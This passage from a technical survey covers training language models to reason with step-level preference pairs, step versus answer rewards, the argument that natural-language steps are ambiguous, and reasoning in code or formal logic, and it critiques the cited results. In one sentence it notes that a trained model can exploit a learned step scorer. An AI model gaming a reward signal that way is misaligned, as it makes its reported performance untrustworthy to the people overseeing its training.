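*Step-DPO* (Lai, Tian and colleagues, 2024) needs only one judgement per wrong chain. The model attempts problems with known answers, and a program collects the attempts that fail. A person or GPT-4 reads each failed attempt up to its first mistake. The model then writes several new continuations from just before the mistake. The chosen step is the first step of a continuation that reaches the right answer. For chain D, the shared beginning is "2 cans of 3 make 6", the rejected step is "5 + 6 = 12" and the chosen step is "5 + 6 = 11". The loss is the same as for one CPO pair.

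The model can generate the preferred step itself, so nobody has to write a correction. Lai and colleagues found that the model's own steps worked better than ones written by people or GPT-4, because text in an unfamiliar style has a very low probability under the model at first and is harder to reinforce. A continuation can reach the right answer even after a bad first step, so the chosen steps sometimes needed another check.

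They made about 10,000 pairs. Raghavendra and colleagues paid $0.0011 per GPT-4o judgement, and at ten times that price, finding the errors would cost about $110. Training on these pairs raised the MATH accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2 model from 61.7% to 64.7%, but that of a 7-billion-parameter one only from 54.8% to 55.8%. Gains on GSM8K were at most 1.6 points, and one model did not improve.

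*MDPO* (2025) also found that step pairs helped more on harder problems. Training on two coarser kinds of pair raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K from 81.7% to 83.2%, and adding step pairs raised it only to 83.4%. On MATH, which is harder, step pairs alone raised the same model's accuracy from 54.2% to 55.9%.

Xu, Mao and colleagues object in *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) that Step-DPO ignores every step except the first wrong one and relies on people or GPT-4 to find it. They train a process reward model on automatically generated labels and use its scores to weight every step in both the preferred and rejected chains. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes another approach, CausalFlow, which tests whether changing a step makes the failure disappear.

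### Ranking a whole tree

A search tree usually contains many failed paths, some much better than others, but DPO compares only two at a time. Liao, Chu and Wang (2024), in *TPO*, train on all of them together. They started with Lai and colleagues' problems and had a 7-billion-parameter model branch off from intermediate steps of the correct solutions, until each problem had ten chains. ChatGPT scored each chain from −100 to 100, with a correct chain as a reference. The loss then covers every pair of chains with different scores:

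$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{TPO}} = -\sum_{v_i > v_j} \lambda_{ij} \log \sigma(r_i - r_j)$$

Here v is a chain's score, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and r is β times its log-ratio, as in DPO. One factor in the weight λ is |2^{v_i} − 2^{v_j}|. If chains A, D and B scored 1, 0.5 and 0.2, this factor would be 0.85 for A against B, 0.59 for A against D and 0.27 for D against B. The model would therefore learn most from the pair with the largest difference, but it would also learn that D is better than B. The other factor depends on where the model currently ranks the two chains.

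TPO also compares the chains step by step and gives more weight to pairs of steps with similar meanings. A pair such as "5 + 6 = 11" and "5 + 6 = 12" would get almost double weight, so a small but decisive difference is not lost among the other steps. Liao and colleagues report that TPO consistently beat DPO with five models on four mathematics datasets. Part of the gain may come from the extra chains and ChatGPT's scores.

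### Single thoughts in long traces

Long reasoning traces are harder to divide into steps that are simply right or wrong, because the model often tries an approach, drops it and returns to it later. *SteadyThought* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) instead compares whole "thoughts", stretches of a trace that follow one line of reasoning. The aim is to stop models from abandoning a promising approach too early.

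Each paragraph break is checked for two signs of a change of direction: a phrase such as "alternatively", and high uncertainty about the next token on both sides of the break. The uncertainty threshold is set so that at least 80% of the breaks it flags are real changes of direction.

The model then gets the question and one of its thoughts, and has to continue without changing direction. A program enforces this by making it almost impossible for the model to write words such as "wait", "but" and "however". If the continuation reaches the right answer, it becomes the chosen text, and the rest of the original trace becomes the rejected text, even if it also reached the right answer but took longer.

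The chosen text is usually much shorter, which can distort plain DPO. Peng and colleagues therefore use a loss that divides each log-probability by the length of the text:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|} \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, T) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|} \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, T) - \gamma\right)$$

T is the thought that both texts continue, and γ is the margin by which the chosen text's score should exceed the rejected text's. The method uses no reference model. Across four models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, it shortened responses by an average of 19 to 35% and raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

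Their comparison of training methods helps to separate the effect of the smaller unit from that of the new loss. These are the results for Qwen3 8B:

| Training | AIME 2024, % | Tokens | MATH-500, % | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1 | 10,895 | 91.4 | 4,724 |
| SFT on single thoughts | 60.8 | 8,663 | 91.4 | 3,020 |
| DPO on whole traces | 60.8 | 10,812 | 91.8 | 4,495 |
| DPO on single thoughts | 60.0 | 10,628 | 92.8 | 4,594 |
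| Length-normalised loss, whole traces | 60.8 | 9,151 | 93.6 | 2,908 |
| SteadyThought | 64.6 | 7,640 | 93.4 | 2,139 |

Moving from whole traces to single thoughts made little difference with plain DPO, but with the length-normalised loss it cut token use by another 17% on AIME and 26% on MATH-500. AIME accuracy rose by about one problem out of 30, averaged over eight runs, and MATH-500 accuracy fell by one problem.

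Such training could make a model stick to bad ideas. To test this, Peng and colleagues had models continue from an incorrect first thought. After training, Qwen3 8B recovered and reached the right answer 26.6% of the time, up from 23.5%, and its continuations were shorter.

### Step labels against answer labels in 2026

The clearest recent result in favour of step labels comes from a very small model. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K. One reward checked only the final answer, and another was the share of steps whose results matched the human-written solution. Accuracy was 53.8% with the answer reward and 63.7% with the step reward.

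The step reward used more information than the answer reward, because it drew on people's worked solutions as well as their answers. It can also penalise good reasoning. If the reference solution to Roger's problem has 6 and then 11, a chain that adds the cans one at a time (5 + 3 = 8, then 8 + 3 = 11) gets only half the reward. A mixture of 10% step reward and 90% answer reward scored 49.3%, less than either reward alone, so chance or the training settings may account for differences of several points.

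On 45 questions, Palandye and colleagues rated 56% of the chains as valid before any training, 40% after training with answer rewards and 22% after training with step rewards. They also write that step rewards made the reasoning more valid, which these figures contradict. The model trained with step rewards wrote longer chains that often contradicted themselves.

Larger systems seldom have a reference solution to match, so they need a learned scorer, which a model can exploit. DeepSeek avoided such scorers for this reason when training R1 to reason. *VeriGate* (2026) likewise notes that answer rewards are reliable but give little information, while process reward models give more but can be biased. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) instead proposes checking steps with programs, which requires steps written in a form that a program can read.

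*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, an August 2026 survey, reports that automatic labels from repeated completion can be worse than labels from people or language-model judges. It also describes PRIME, which derives step rewards from answer labels, so nobody has to label steps separately. PRIME updates its scorer as the model changes.

*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) trains a step judge in a similar way. The judge reasons about a solution, labels each step and then predicts whether the final answer is right, and it is rewarded only for that prediction. A judge with 4 billion parameters, trained on 3,200 solutions, scored 85.2 on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical solutions. It beat every trained process reward model in the comparison, but not OpenAI's o1-mini. Step-level feedback is therefore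 still useful in mathematics, but when a program can check the answers, there is little reason left to pay people for a million step labels.

Human labels should be more useful on tasks where answers are hard to check, but judging steps is also harder there. *PRO-Step* (2026) trains models to search for documents and answer questions from them, using step labels from a 32-billion-parameter model. On 50 attempts, the researchers' labels matched the model's 84% of the time. When a stronger model checked the labels, agreement was 0.82 for answers and 0.52 for searches, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was only 0.12 for reasoning steps, which were judged on whether they added new and useful information.

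## The argument that natural-language steps are ambiguous

The training chains described so far consist mostly of ordinary sentences, which some researchers see as a weakness. *Code Prompting* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) argues that natural language is inherently ambiguous, so a rationale can confuse a model and misguide its reasoning. *Language Models can be Logical Solvers* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) links the ambiguity and complexity of natural language to invented facts and unfaithful reasoning. *CoT-RAG* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) repeats the argument. All three papers use it to justify having models reason in code, logic or something similar.

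None of them spends more than a few sentences on it. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. A sentence can have several meanings.
2. A model writes each step on the basis of the earlier text, including that sentence.
3. If the model takes the sentence in the wrong sense, the mistake spreads to later steps.
4. Training on such sentences teaches the model to confuse the meanings.

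The conclusion is that developers should train models on steps in a language where every expression has one meaning.

Suppose a training chain for Roger's problem reads "Roger started with 5. He bought 2 cans of 3. That makes 6." The last sentence can mean that he bought 6 balls or that he has 6 in all. A model following the first meaning goes on to compute 5 + 6 = 11, while one following the second stops and answers 6. A program with the lines `bought = 2 * 3` and `total = 5 + bought` keeps the two quantities separate. Part of that clarity comes from the variable names, which are English words, and `n = 6` alone would be as ambiguous as the original sentence.

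### Three things called ambiguity

Hu and colleagues illustrate the argument with a puzzle about a coin that starts heads up. Christian and Lewis don't flip it, Becker does, and the model has to say whether the coin is still heads up. The question includes a note that "flip" means "reverse", but GPT-3.5 treated Becker's flip as a toss with an unknown result and answered "unknown". In another of their examples, the word "still" seems to have caused the error. The chain correctly ended with the coin heads up again after two flips, but the answer was "No", apparently because the coin had not stayed heads up throughout.

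These cases involve words with two meanings, as the argument requires. But both words come from the question, and adding more natural language to the prompt prevented most of the errors. On puzzles with five people, GPT-3.5 got 67.8% right when asked to think step by step, and 99.0% when the prompt included eight worked examples in ordinary sentences.

A second kind of ambiguity comes from an unstated premise rather than a word with two meanings. In one arithmetic problem, a school cafeteria orders 43 red and 32 green apples, only 2 students want fruit, and the question is how many apples are left over. The number of apples per student is not given. The expected answer is 73, which is correct if each student gets one, but the model wrote a program that gave each student two and got 71.

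Hu and colleagues found that ambiguity in a question disturbed a model's answers more when it reasoned in code than when it reasoned in sentences. They took five ambiguous questions, wrote a clear version of each, and had the model answer every version 15 times in code and 15 times in sentences. Five questions are very few, but the result has a plausible explanation. In sentences, a model can subtract 2 from 75 even when the 2 counts students and the 75 counts apples. A program that defines the number of apples needed has to include a value for apples per student, and the model may supply one that the question does not give.

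Chains have unstated premises too. The step from 5 + 6 = 11 to "Roger has 11 balls" assumes that he has not lost any. *VeriCoT* (2025) describes a way to find such gaps. A model translates each step into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether the formula follows from what the chain has already established. If it doesn't, the system looks for premises in the source text that would support it, and reports an error if it finds none. *Mind the Gap* (2025) deals with whole steps that are missing, which it calls "thought leaps". The researchers deleted steps from complete mathematical chains and trained a 7-billion-parameter model to find and fill the gaps.

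In its third use, "ambiguous" means that one answer has many valid rationales. Roger's total can be written as 5 + 2 × 3 or 5 + 3 + 3, and a writer can explain either in dozens of ways. A student model cannot predict which version comes next, so its training loss stays above zero even if every version is clear.

| What "ambiguity" means | Example from Roger's problem | Does code remove it? |
|---|---|---|
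| Several meanings | "That makes 6" can mean bought or in all | Mostly, if the variables have clear names |
| Unstated premises | Roger has not lost a ball | No, though it can force the writer to supply a missing value |
| Many valid rationales | 5 + 2 × 3 or 5 + 3 + 3 | No, because many programs also give 11 |

The argument depends on sentences with several meanings, but some of the research that people might cite for it concerns the other two.

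### A formal account

Tutunov, Grosnit and colleagues (2023) define ambiguity mathematically in *Why Can Large Language Models Generate Correct Chain-of-Thoughts?* They assume that a writer starts with a hidden context c, such as doing arithmetic, and that each message x_i (the question or a step) expresses a hidden intention θ_i, such as counting the balls Roger bought. In this model, the intention depends on the context and everything before it, but the wording depends only on the intention.

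The ambiguity ε of a chain is the probability that a reader who sees only the text would be wrong about the true context c* or any of the true intentions θ*:

$$\epsilon(x_0, \dots, x_m) = 1 - q(c^*, \theta_0^*, \dots, \theta_m^* \mid x_0, \dots, x_m)$$

Here q is the probability under the true process that produces language. Suppose a reader of Roger's chain is sure of everything except "that makes 6", and thinks it 60% likely that the writer meant the balls Roger bought. If the writer did mean that, the ambiguity is 0.4. If the next step is "5 + 6 = 11", the reader becomes almost certain and the ambiguity falls to nearly zero.

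Tutunov and colleagues then consider a model that reads N worked examples and a new question x₀. They compare the probability that it gives to a chain with the probability the chain would have in the true language if the context were known. If every example has an ambiguity of at most δ, and δ is below one half, then

$$\big|\,p_{\text{LLM}}(\text{chain} \mid x_0, Z_1, \dots, Z_N) - q(\text{chain} \mid x_0, c^*)\,\big| \le \eta\,\rho^N$$

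$$\rho = \frac{\delta}{1 - \delta}, \qquad \eta = \frac{2\,\epsilon(x_0)}{1 - \epsilon(x_0)}$$

where Z₁ to Z_N are the examples and η depends on the ambiguity of the question. The gap therefore shrinks geometrically as the number of examples grows.

If each example has an ambiguity of one third, ρ is 0.5, and four examples give ρ^N = 0.5⁴ = 0.0625. If the question is also one third ambiguous, η is 1 and the gap is at most 0.0625. A chain with a probability of 0.3 in the true language would then have a probability between about 0.24 and 0.36 under the model. With eight examples, the gap is at most about 0.004. ρ^N falls more slowly when the examples are more ambiguous. At an ambiguity of 0.4, four examples only reduce it to about 0.2.

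This is an optimistic result, because it implies that enough moderately ambiguous examples are as good as a few clear ones. But it relies on strong assumptions:

- The model has learned the distribution of human text perfectly.
- The examples and the question share the same context.
- Every context is equally common. Tutunov and colleagues also give a version without this assumption, in which the bound is multiplied by γ^N, where γ measures how uneven the contexts are. With ρ = 0.5 and γ = 2, extra examples would not reduce the bound at all.

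They also suggest that splitting an ambiguous chain into more and finer steps can make it clear enough, assuming that ambiguity vanishes as a chain gets longer. But by their own definition, ambiguity can grow with length, because a reader has to identify every intention in the chain. If each of 20 steps left an independent 5% doubt, the ambiguity of the whole chain would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64, which is too high for the bound to shrink.

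The theorem gives little indication of whether misreading a step does any harm. It compares the model with an ideal writer who knows the context but not the intentions. Under its assumptions, a model that has recognised the context matches this ideal exactly, however vague the individual steps are. The theorem also concerns few-shot prompting, not fine-tuning, so it does not cover what a model would learn from thousands of ambiguous chains. Tutunov and colleagues report no experiments and note that nobody has a rigorous way to measure the ambiguity of a given chain.

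### Hazel Kim's measurements

Hazel Kim (2024), in *How Ambiguous Are the Rationales for Natural Language Reasoning?*, trained models on rationales and gave each rationale an ambiguity score. The tasks were multiple-choice questions about everyday life and science. Kim used GPT-NeoX, an open model with 20 billion parameters, to generate rationales for the answer options, then trained T5-base, a much smaller Google model, to choose an answer using the question and the rationales.

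The score combines the probability that T5-base gives to an answer a before and after this training, where x is the question with its options and rationales:

$$H = -P_{\text{after}}(a \mid x)\,\log P_{\text{before}}(a \mid x)$$

Kim calls a rationale ambiguous if its score is at or above the average for the dataset. Suppose training raises the probability of an answer from 0.2 to 0.9. The score is 0.9 × 1.61, or about 1.45. If the probability had started at 0.8 instead, the score would be only 0.20. The first rationale might be clear and still count as ambiguous, only because T5-base did not expect the answer. A different model could give the same text a different score. Some rationales will always be at or above the average, even in a dataset where every sentence has only one meaning.

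The score therefore measures uncertainty about answers, not about what sentences mean. Kim attributes the ambiguity to the many kinds of reasoning people can use to justify an answer, and this explanation also fits the third sense best.

Kim started from the finding that accuracy on CommonsenseQA stopped rising after a certain amount of training data, whether people or a model had written the rationales. Kim attributes this to noise in the rationales, but the cause could also be the small size of the model, T5-base, or a limit on what these rationales can teach. T5-base was also overfitting, since its accuracy was far higher on the training questions than on new ones.

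To deal with ambiguous rationales, Kim trained T5-base once on all the data and once on only the high-scoring part, then used both models together. Average accuracy on four datasets was 62.55%, against 54.80% for the best earlier method that also used one model to write rationales and another to answer. The gap is 7.75 points, although the results table gives it as 7.04. About half of the gain came from one dataset of yes-or-no questions. Kim did not compare this with using a second model trained on randomly chosen rationales, so the improvement may come from combining two models or from extra training on hard questions, and may have little to do with ambiguity.

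Another of Kim's results is more relevant to the fourth premise. T5-base trained on machine-written rationales scored 59.5% on CommonsenseQA when it read machine-written rationales at test time, and 81.9% when it read human ones. Training it on human rationales instead raised either score by only about 4.5 points. Some of the 22-point difference probably arises because the human rationales, from ECQA, explain why the right option is right. Even so, the quality of the rationales mattered much more at test time than in training.

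### Does a wrong reading spread?

The first premise is true of isolated sentences, but a model always reads a step in context. The question about Roger gives the numbers 5, 2 and 3, which rule out a total of 6. The interesting cases are steps whose context leaves more than one reading possible, or settles the reading only later.

Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, provides the most direct evidence on what happens then. The October study tests 24 open models on garden-path sentences, which lead the reader to misread their structure at first. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer at first seems to be what the man hunted, but "ran" shows that "the deer" is the subject of a new clause.

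Ding then gave each model an unrelated fragment such as "While the nurse washed" and measured the odds it assigned to the next noun being the verb's object. On average, these odds were roughly twice as high after a garden-path sentence as after control sentences matched for commas and verbs. This effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the noun really is the object. When 12 of the models wrote their own continuations, the share with an object rose by an average of 5 percentage points.

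The effect occurs because these models compute an internal state for each token in order, use it when processing later tokens, and do not revise it. The states for "the deer" are therefore fixed before the model reaches "ran". When Ding replaced those states in two large models, almost all of the effect disappeared.

This supports the third premise, because the first reading of a step can persist after a later step settles its meaning. Similarly, when a text stated a value and then corrected it, the old value still influenced later predictions in 8 of 9 models. A model that writes "That makes 6 in all. No, 6 new balls" might therefore still be slightly biased towards 6 as the answer.

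The effect is much too weak to support the argument, however. Ding measured a shift in the grammar of later sentences, not errors on reasoning problems. The same garden-path sentences also raised the probability that models assigned to the corrected structure, especially when the correction was surprising, which partly cancelled the first effect. The misreading may also be incomplete. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports that a model activated internal features for both readings of such sentences.

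The internal states also count against the second premise, or at least against the assumption that a step passes on only what its words say. When a model has just multiplied 2 by 3 and writes "that makes 6", its state at "6" may well contain the information that these are the balls Roger bought. The next step can use that state even though the sentence doesn't say what the 6 counts. A student trained on a teacher's chains receives only the words, not the teacher's states, so ambiguity should matter more in distillation than when a model continues its own chain.

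Researchers can test how much the written steps convey by giving them to another model. *Reasoning Relay* (2025) describes cutting chains off partway and having a second model finish them. In *Reasoning that Travels* (2026), a second model solved problems with the help of the first one's trace, and complete traces often worked across models. This suggests the written steps usually convey enough, but it isn't conclusive, because a complete trace may simply contain the answer and the second model may be able to solve the problem unaided.

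A misread step also matters only if the answer depends on it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) found that when a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered GSM8K problems correctly, there was very often no single consequential step. Roger's problem is easy enough that the model would probably get 11 however it phrased the multiplication. On harder problems, a misreading is more likely to change the answer.

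### Does training teach the confusion?

The fourth premise has less support than the others. If "that makes 6" comes before "5 + 6 = 11" in the training chain, the SFT loss falls when the student treats 6 as the number of balls Roger bought. An ambiguous sentence with a correct continuation therefore gives the student practice in choosing the right meaning. Training would confuse the student only if similar sentences had different continuations and nothing in the question showed which was right.

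The earlier experiments with faulty traces also count against this premise. Wrong traces taught a student nearly as much as correct ones, which suggests that sentences with two meanings might do little harm. The experiments are less reassuring about missing steps and premises, because shuffled steps did more harm than false ones, and some vague steps resemble shuffled ones. For example, a chain that goes straight from "Roger started with 5" to "so 5 + 6 = 11" doesn't show where the 6 comes from.

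Comparisons of sentences with symbols also leave the question open. When Feng and colleagues rewrote their symbolic training steps as sentences, accuracy fell by 15 to 37 points, but Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025) found in *Dissecting Logical Reasoning in LLMs* that training on sentences gave the most consistent gains. Ambiguity probably did not cause the fall, because Feng and colleagues replaced formulas such as Green('Charlie', True) with sentences such as "Charlie is green", which are just as clear. Zhou and colleagues also warn that undefined symbols can be ambiguous.

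Li, Fang and colleagues use accuracy on GSM8K to infer the harm that ambiguity does. They cite an average of 46.6% for ordinary chains and 64.2% for a method in which the model writes its steps in a Python-like language and an interpreter runs them. But an interpreter does not make arithmetic mistakes, and that could explain much of the difference even if every sentence in the ordinary chains was clear.

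### How to isolate ambiguity

Most of the recent studies that directly measure ambiguity look at questions, not reasoning steps. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) notes that reasoning models can generate thousands of tokens based on a wrong interpretation and reinforce the error as they go. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with ambiguous requirements, such as shifting digits "in a direction" without naming the direction. About half of the requirements that the models flagged as ambiguous were clear, and the models rarely located the ambiguity in more than 23% of cases. Writing the solution in code hides this kind of ambiguity without resolving it, because the program has to shift the digits one way or the other.

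An experiment to test this argument would have to change only the clarity of a step. Researchers could write two versions of each training chain that differ in a single step, such as "The cans hold 6 balls" and "That makes 6 balls". Both versions would have the same numbers, the same later steps and about the same length. Researchers would then train two copies of the same student model, one on each version, and test both on the same new problems.

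Several variations would test the premises separately:

- **Premise 2:** A second model could continue the chains from just after the ambiguous step. If it misread the step more often than the model that wrote it, the writer must have been using information that was not in the words.
- **Premise 3:** Some chains could go straight from the ambiguous step to the answer, with no later step to settle the meaning. If these students did no worse, later steps would not be what protects a model from a wrong reading.
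- **Premise 4:** The training data could also include problems where "that makes 6" does mean the total, for example because Roger had 2 balls and bought 4. Researchers could then vary the share of these problems and count how often students answered 6 to the original question. If the premise is right, more mixed usage should produce more of these mistakes.

The researchers could not rely on a language model to write the ambiguous sentences. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (2026) points out that a model has to interpret an ambiguous question to rephrase it, so the new version tends to have only one meaning. Asking a model to list the possible meanings is also unreliable. In an example from *Ambiguity in LLMs is a concept missing problem* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave two interpretations of an ambiguous sentence, but both meant the same thing. People would have to write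 the sentences, or templates for them, and other people would have to confirm that readers disagree about what the sentences mean.

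## Training models to reason in code or formal logic

One response to the ambiguity argument is to have the model write its steps as a program. For Roger's problem, the chain could be:

```python
balls_at_start = 5
cans = 2
balls_per_can = 3
balls_bought = cans * balls_per_can
total = balls_at_start + balls_bought
print(total)
```

Every number now has a label for what it counts, and every line shows which earlier values it uses. The model never writes 6 or 11, because an interpreter, the software that runs the code, calculates them. But Python doesn't check that the calculation makes sense, so it would also run `balls_at_start + cans + balls_per_can` and print 10 instead of 11.

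### Programs run by an interpreter

The first well-known versions of this idea used prompting. In *PAL* (2023), Gao, Madaan and colleagues gave OpenAI's Codex worked examples written as short programs, and it solved 72% of GSM8K problems, about 15 percentage points more than the much larger PaLM with ordinary chains of thought. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2023) reports an average gain of about 12% over ordinary chains on mathematical and financial questions. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues had the model translate each question into code or another formal language, which a solver then ran. This method beat ordinary chains on nine of ten benchmarks.

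*Chain of Code* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2023) extends code-based reasoning to steps that no interpreter can run. A program might call a function such as `is_sarcastic(sentence)`, which doesn't exist. When the interpreter reaches that line, the model supplies the result and the interpreter continues. The method scored 84% on BIG-Bench Hard, 12 points more than ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning.

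### What the interpreter contributes

Error-free arithmetic could explain much of such a gain. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing numbers in GSM8K with much larger ones. Codex's accuracy with ordinary chains of thought fell from about 66% to a little over 20%, while PAL's fell only from 72% to about 61%. The wording stayed the same, so most of the increase in the gap must come from the arithmetic.

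*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) separates planning from execution. In Roger's problem, planning turns the story into 5 + 2 × 3, and execution works out the result. The paper found that a chain of thought mainly helps with execution. Models did better still when they wrote only the plan and a solver executed it.

Their wider survey supports this finding. It covers 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers, along with their own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets. In the published comparisons, chain-of-thought reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, up to 95% of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the response.

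If the benefit lies mostly in execution, ambiguity can explain less of it, because misreading the question is a planning error. Ambiguity could still explain some of the benefit, since a model can also misread its own steps while executing a good plan. Models that work through the symbols themselves, without an interpreter, provide better evidence about the effect of the language used for the steps.

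### Imitating a solver's steps

LoGiPT, the model that Feng and colleagues trained in *Language Models can be Logical Solvers*, is one of these. It answers puzzles made of facts ("Charlie is green") and rules ("if someone is green, they are rough"). In the usual approach, a language model translates the puzzle into a formal language and an external solver answers it, so a single syntax error in the translation can prevent the solver from running.

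Feng and colleagues took logic puzzles from the ProofWriter training set that had been translated into symbols, and recorded the steps a solver does not normally show, including the rule it applies, the names it substitutes into the rule and each new fact that results. They then used SFT to train open models with 13 billion parameters to write out these steps as text. At test time, the model translates the English puzzle into symbols and carries out the solver's steps itself.

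The best version answered about 90% of ProofWriter's test questions correctly. GPT-4 scored about 80% when it translated the puzzles for an external solver, and 68% with ordinary chains of thought. This was a narrow test, since the training and test puzzles have the same form and GPT-4 was not trained on them. The earlier comparison, in which rewriting the same steps as equally clear sentences lowered accuracy, is more relevant. The symbols probably helped because their compact, regular format is easy to copy exactly.

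### Chains that are only partly formal

*Improving Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Quasi-Symbolic Abstractions* (Ranaldi, Valentino and colleagues, 2025) introduces QuaSAR, a method that formalises only the parts of a problem that seem to need it. The model first lists the relevant quantities and relations, then restates the problem in a mixture of symbols and words, reasons through it step by step, and gives the answer in a fixed format. In Roger's problem, it might define s as the number of balls he starts with, c as the number of cans and b as the number of balls in each can, write T = s + c × b, and then explain the calculation in sentences.

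With GPT-4o, QuaSAR beat ordinary chains on all seven benchmarks. The paper's introduction reports an average gain of 8%, but the scores in its results table differ by an average of 3.8 points. Leaving out the restatement in symbols lowered scores by about 3.5 points on average, so that stage seems to matter. Faithful CoT, which uses complete translation, had more mixed results. It scored 95.3% on simple word problems (SVAMP), compared with 90.3% for ordinary chains, but 73.6% on the algebra questions in AQuA, compared with 84.3%.

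Smaller models struggled to follow the four stages from a prompt. Across four models and seven benchmarks, QuaSAR scored lower than ordinary chains in 17 of 28 comparisons. Ranaldi and colleagues then had GPT-4o write QuaSAR solutions, discarded about half of them, mostly for wrong answers, and fine-tuned the small models on the rest. The fine-tuned models beat models trained on ordinary chains in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The figures for GSM8K, in per cent correct, are typical:

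| Model | Ordinary chain, prompted | QuaSAR, prompted | Ordinary chains, trained | QuaSAR, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 80.4 | 77.2 | 82.6 | 83.0 |
| Llama 3 1B | 59.3 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 7B | 82.8 | 81.7 | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 64.7 | 64.2 | 65.8 | 69.8 |

The method uses no interpreter, so error-free arithmetic can't explain these gains. The gains are small, and some may come from the fixed order of the stages. When Ranaldi and colleagues shuffled the stages in the training solutions, accuracy fell by about four points.

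### Checking each step with a solver

A solver can also check a chain written in ordinary sentences if a model first translates each step into logic. To find out whether a step follows from the earlier ones, a program combines the earlier statements with the opposite of the step and gives them to the solver. For the last step of Roger's chain, the solver would receive

$$s = 5, \quad c = 2, \quad b = 3, \quad t = s + c \times b, \quad t \neq 11$$

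where t is the total. No set of values makes all five statements true, so t has to be 11 and the step follows.

*VeriCoT* applies this test to law and medicine as well as logic puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into formal logic, and the solver Z3 checks it. Claude also adds missing premises from the source text or common knowledge. A chain fails if any step contradicts what came before, still lacks support after premises are added, or cannot be translated.

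In the main example, Charlie was born in 2005, and one step in the chain is that he is at most 18 in 2023. The missing premise is that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. The researchers write that the system would report a contradiction if the step were "at most 15". By their definitions, that step would be unsupported rather than contradictory, because an age of 14 is consistent with both limits.

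They tested the method on Claude's own chains for three datasets. All figures are percentages:

| Dataset | Subject | Chains that pass | Right answers among those that pass | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | Logic puzzles | 45.2 | 94.1 | 75.8 |
| BioASQ | Biomedical research | 25.3 | 84.3 | 81.4 |
| LegalBench-SARA | US tax law | 15.2 | 87.0 | 80.0 |

A chain that passes is more likely to have the right answer, but a failure is weak evidence that the answer is wrong. On the tax questions, only about one in six chains with right answers passed.

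The researchers used these verdicts in three ways. First, they showed Claude the errors and had it revise its chains. The share of chains that passed rose by 8 to 15 points, but the accuracy of Claude's answers changed by only about two points in either direction. The other two uses were SFT and DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, tested on two of the datasets. SFT used about 1,200 of Claude's chains. DPO used about 900 pairs, each made up of a chain that passed and a chain that failed for the same question.

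| Training | BioASQ, right answers | BioASQ, chains that pass | ProofWriter, right answers | ProofWriter, chains that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.4 | 22.8 | 47.5 | 21.8 |
| SFT on random chains | 78.5 | 22.9 | 47.3 | 24.6 |
| SFT on verified chains | 79.7 | 22.9 | 51.1 | 23.2 |
| SFT on verified chains, then DPO | 79.4 | 26.8 | 51.8 | 27.8 |

SFT on verified chains improved the answers by 1.2 and 3.8 points on the two datasets compared with SFT on random chains, but the model's own chains were no more likely to pass verification. DPO raised the pass rate by about four points on each dataset and hardly changed the answers. Apparently, a model can copy 1,200 valid chains without learning what makes them valid, but it can learn a little about validity from pairs of chains that differ in it.

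The researchers attribute the gain from SFT to the higher share of right answers among verified chains. On this account, the solver filters out wrong answers without an answer key, which is useful for questions that don't have one. The table has no row for chains filtered by known answers, so it can't show whether the solver adds anything when answers are available.

### Running checks inside the chain

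VeriCoT checks a chain after the model has finished it. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, January 2026) instead trains a model to stop after a step, write code that tests that step, read the result and continue. The code can use Z3 for logic or ordinary Python tools for calculation.

To build the training data, they had DeepSeek-R1 write four chains per problem and kept those with the right answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 divided these chains into parts, wrote a formal check for each part and predicted its output. They ran the code, and if the real output matched the prediction, the example went into the dataset. If the two differed only in details such as formatting, a model rewrote the step to fit the real output. They discarded the rest, which left 14,117 examples for SFT. They used another 3,525 hard problems for reinforcement learning with GRPO.

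According to the abstract, the method penalises false intermediate steps, but the reward depends only on the final answer, the format, the length and the number of checks. The result of a check affects the reward only if it changes the model's answer.

Cao and colleagues also trained the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the same data without the checks. SimpleTIR, in the last row, is an earlier model of the same size that runs Python to solve mathematics problems. KOR-Bench tests reasoning with unfamiliar rules. All figures are percentages.

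| Training | KOR-Bench | BIG-Bench Hard | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2 | 41.9 | 60.2 | 6.5 | 30.0 |
| SFT, sentences only | 30.4 | 55.9 | 56.6 | 8.5 | 36.3 |
| SFT with checks | 48.0 | 68.5 | 77.2 | 20.0 | 49.8 |
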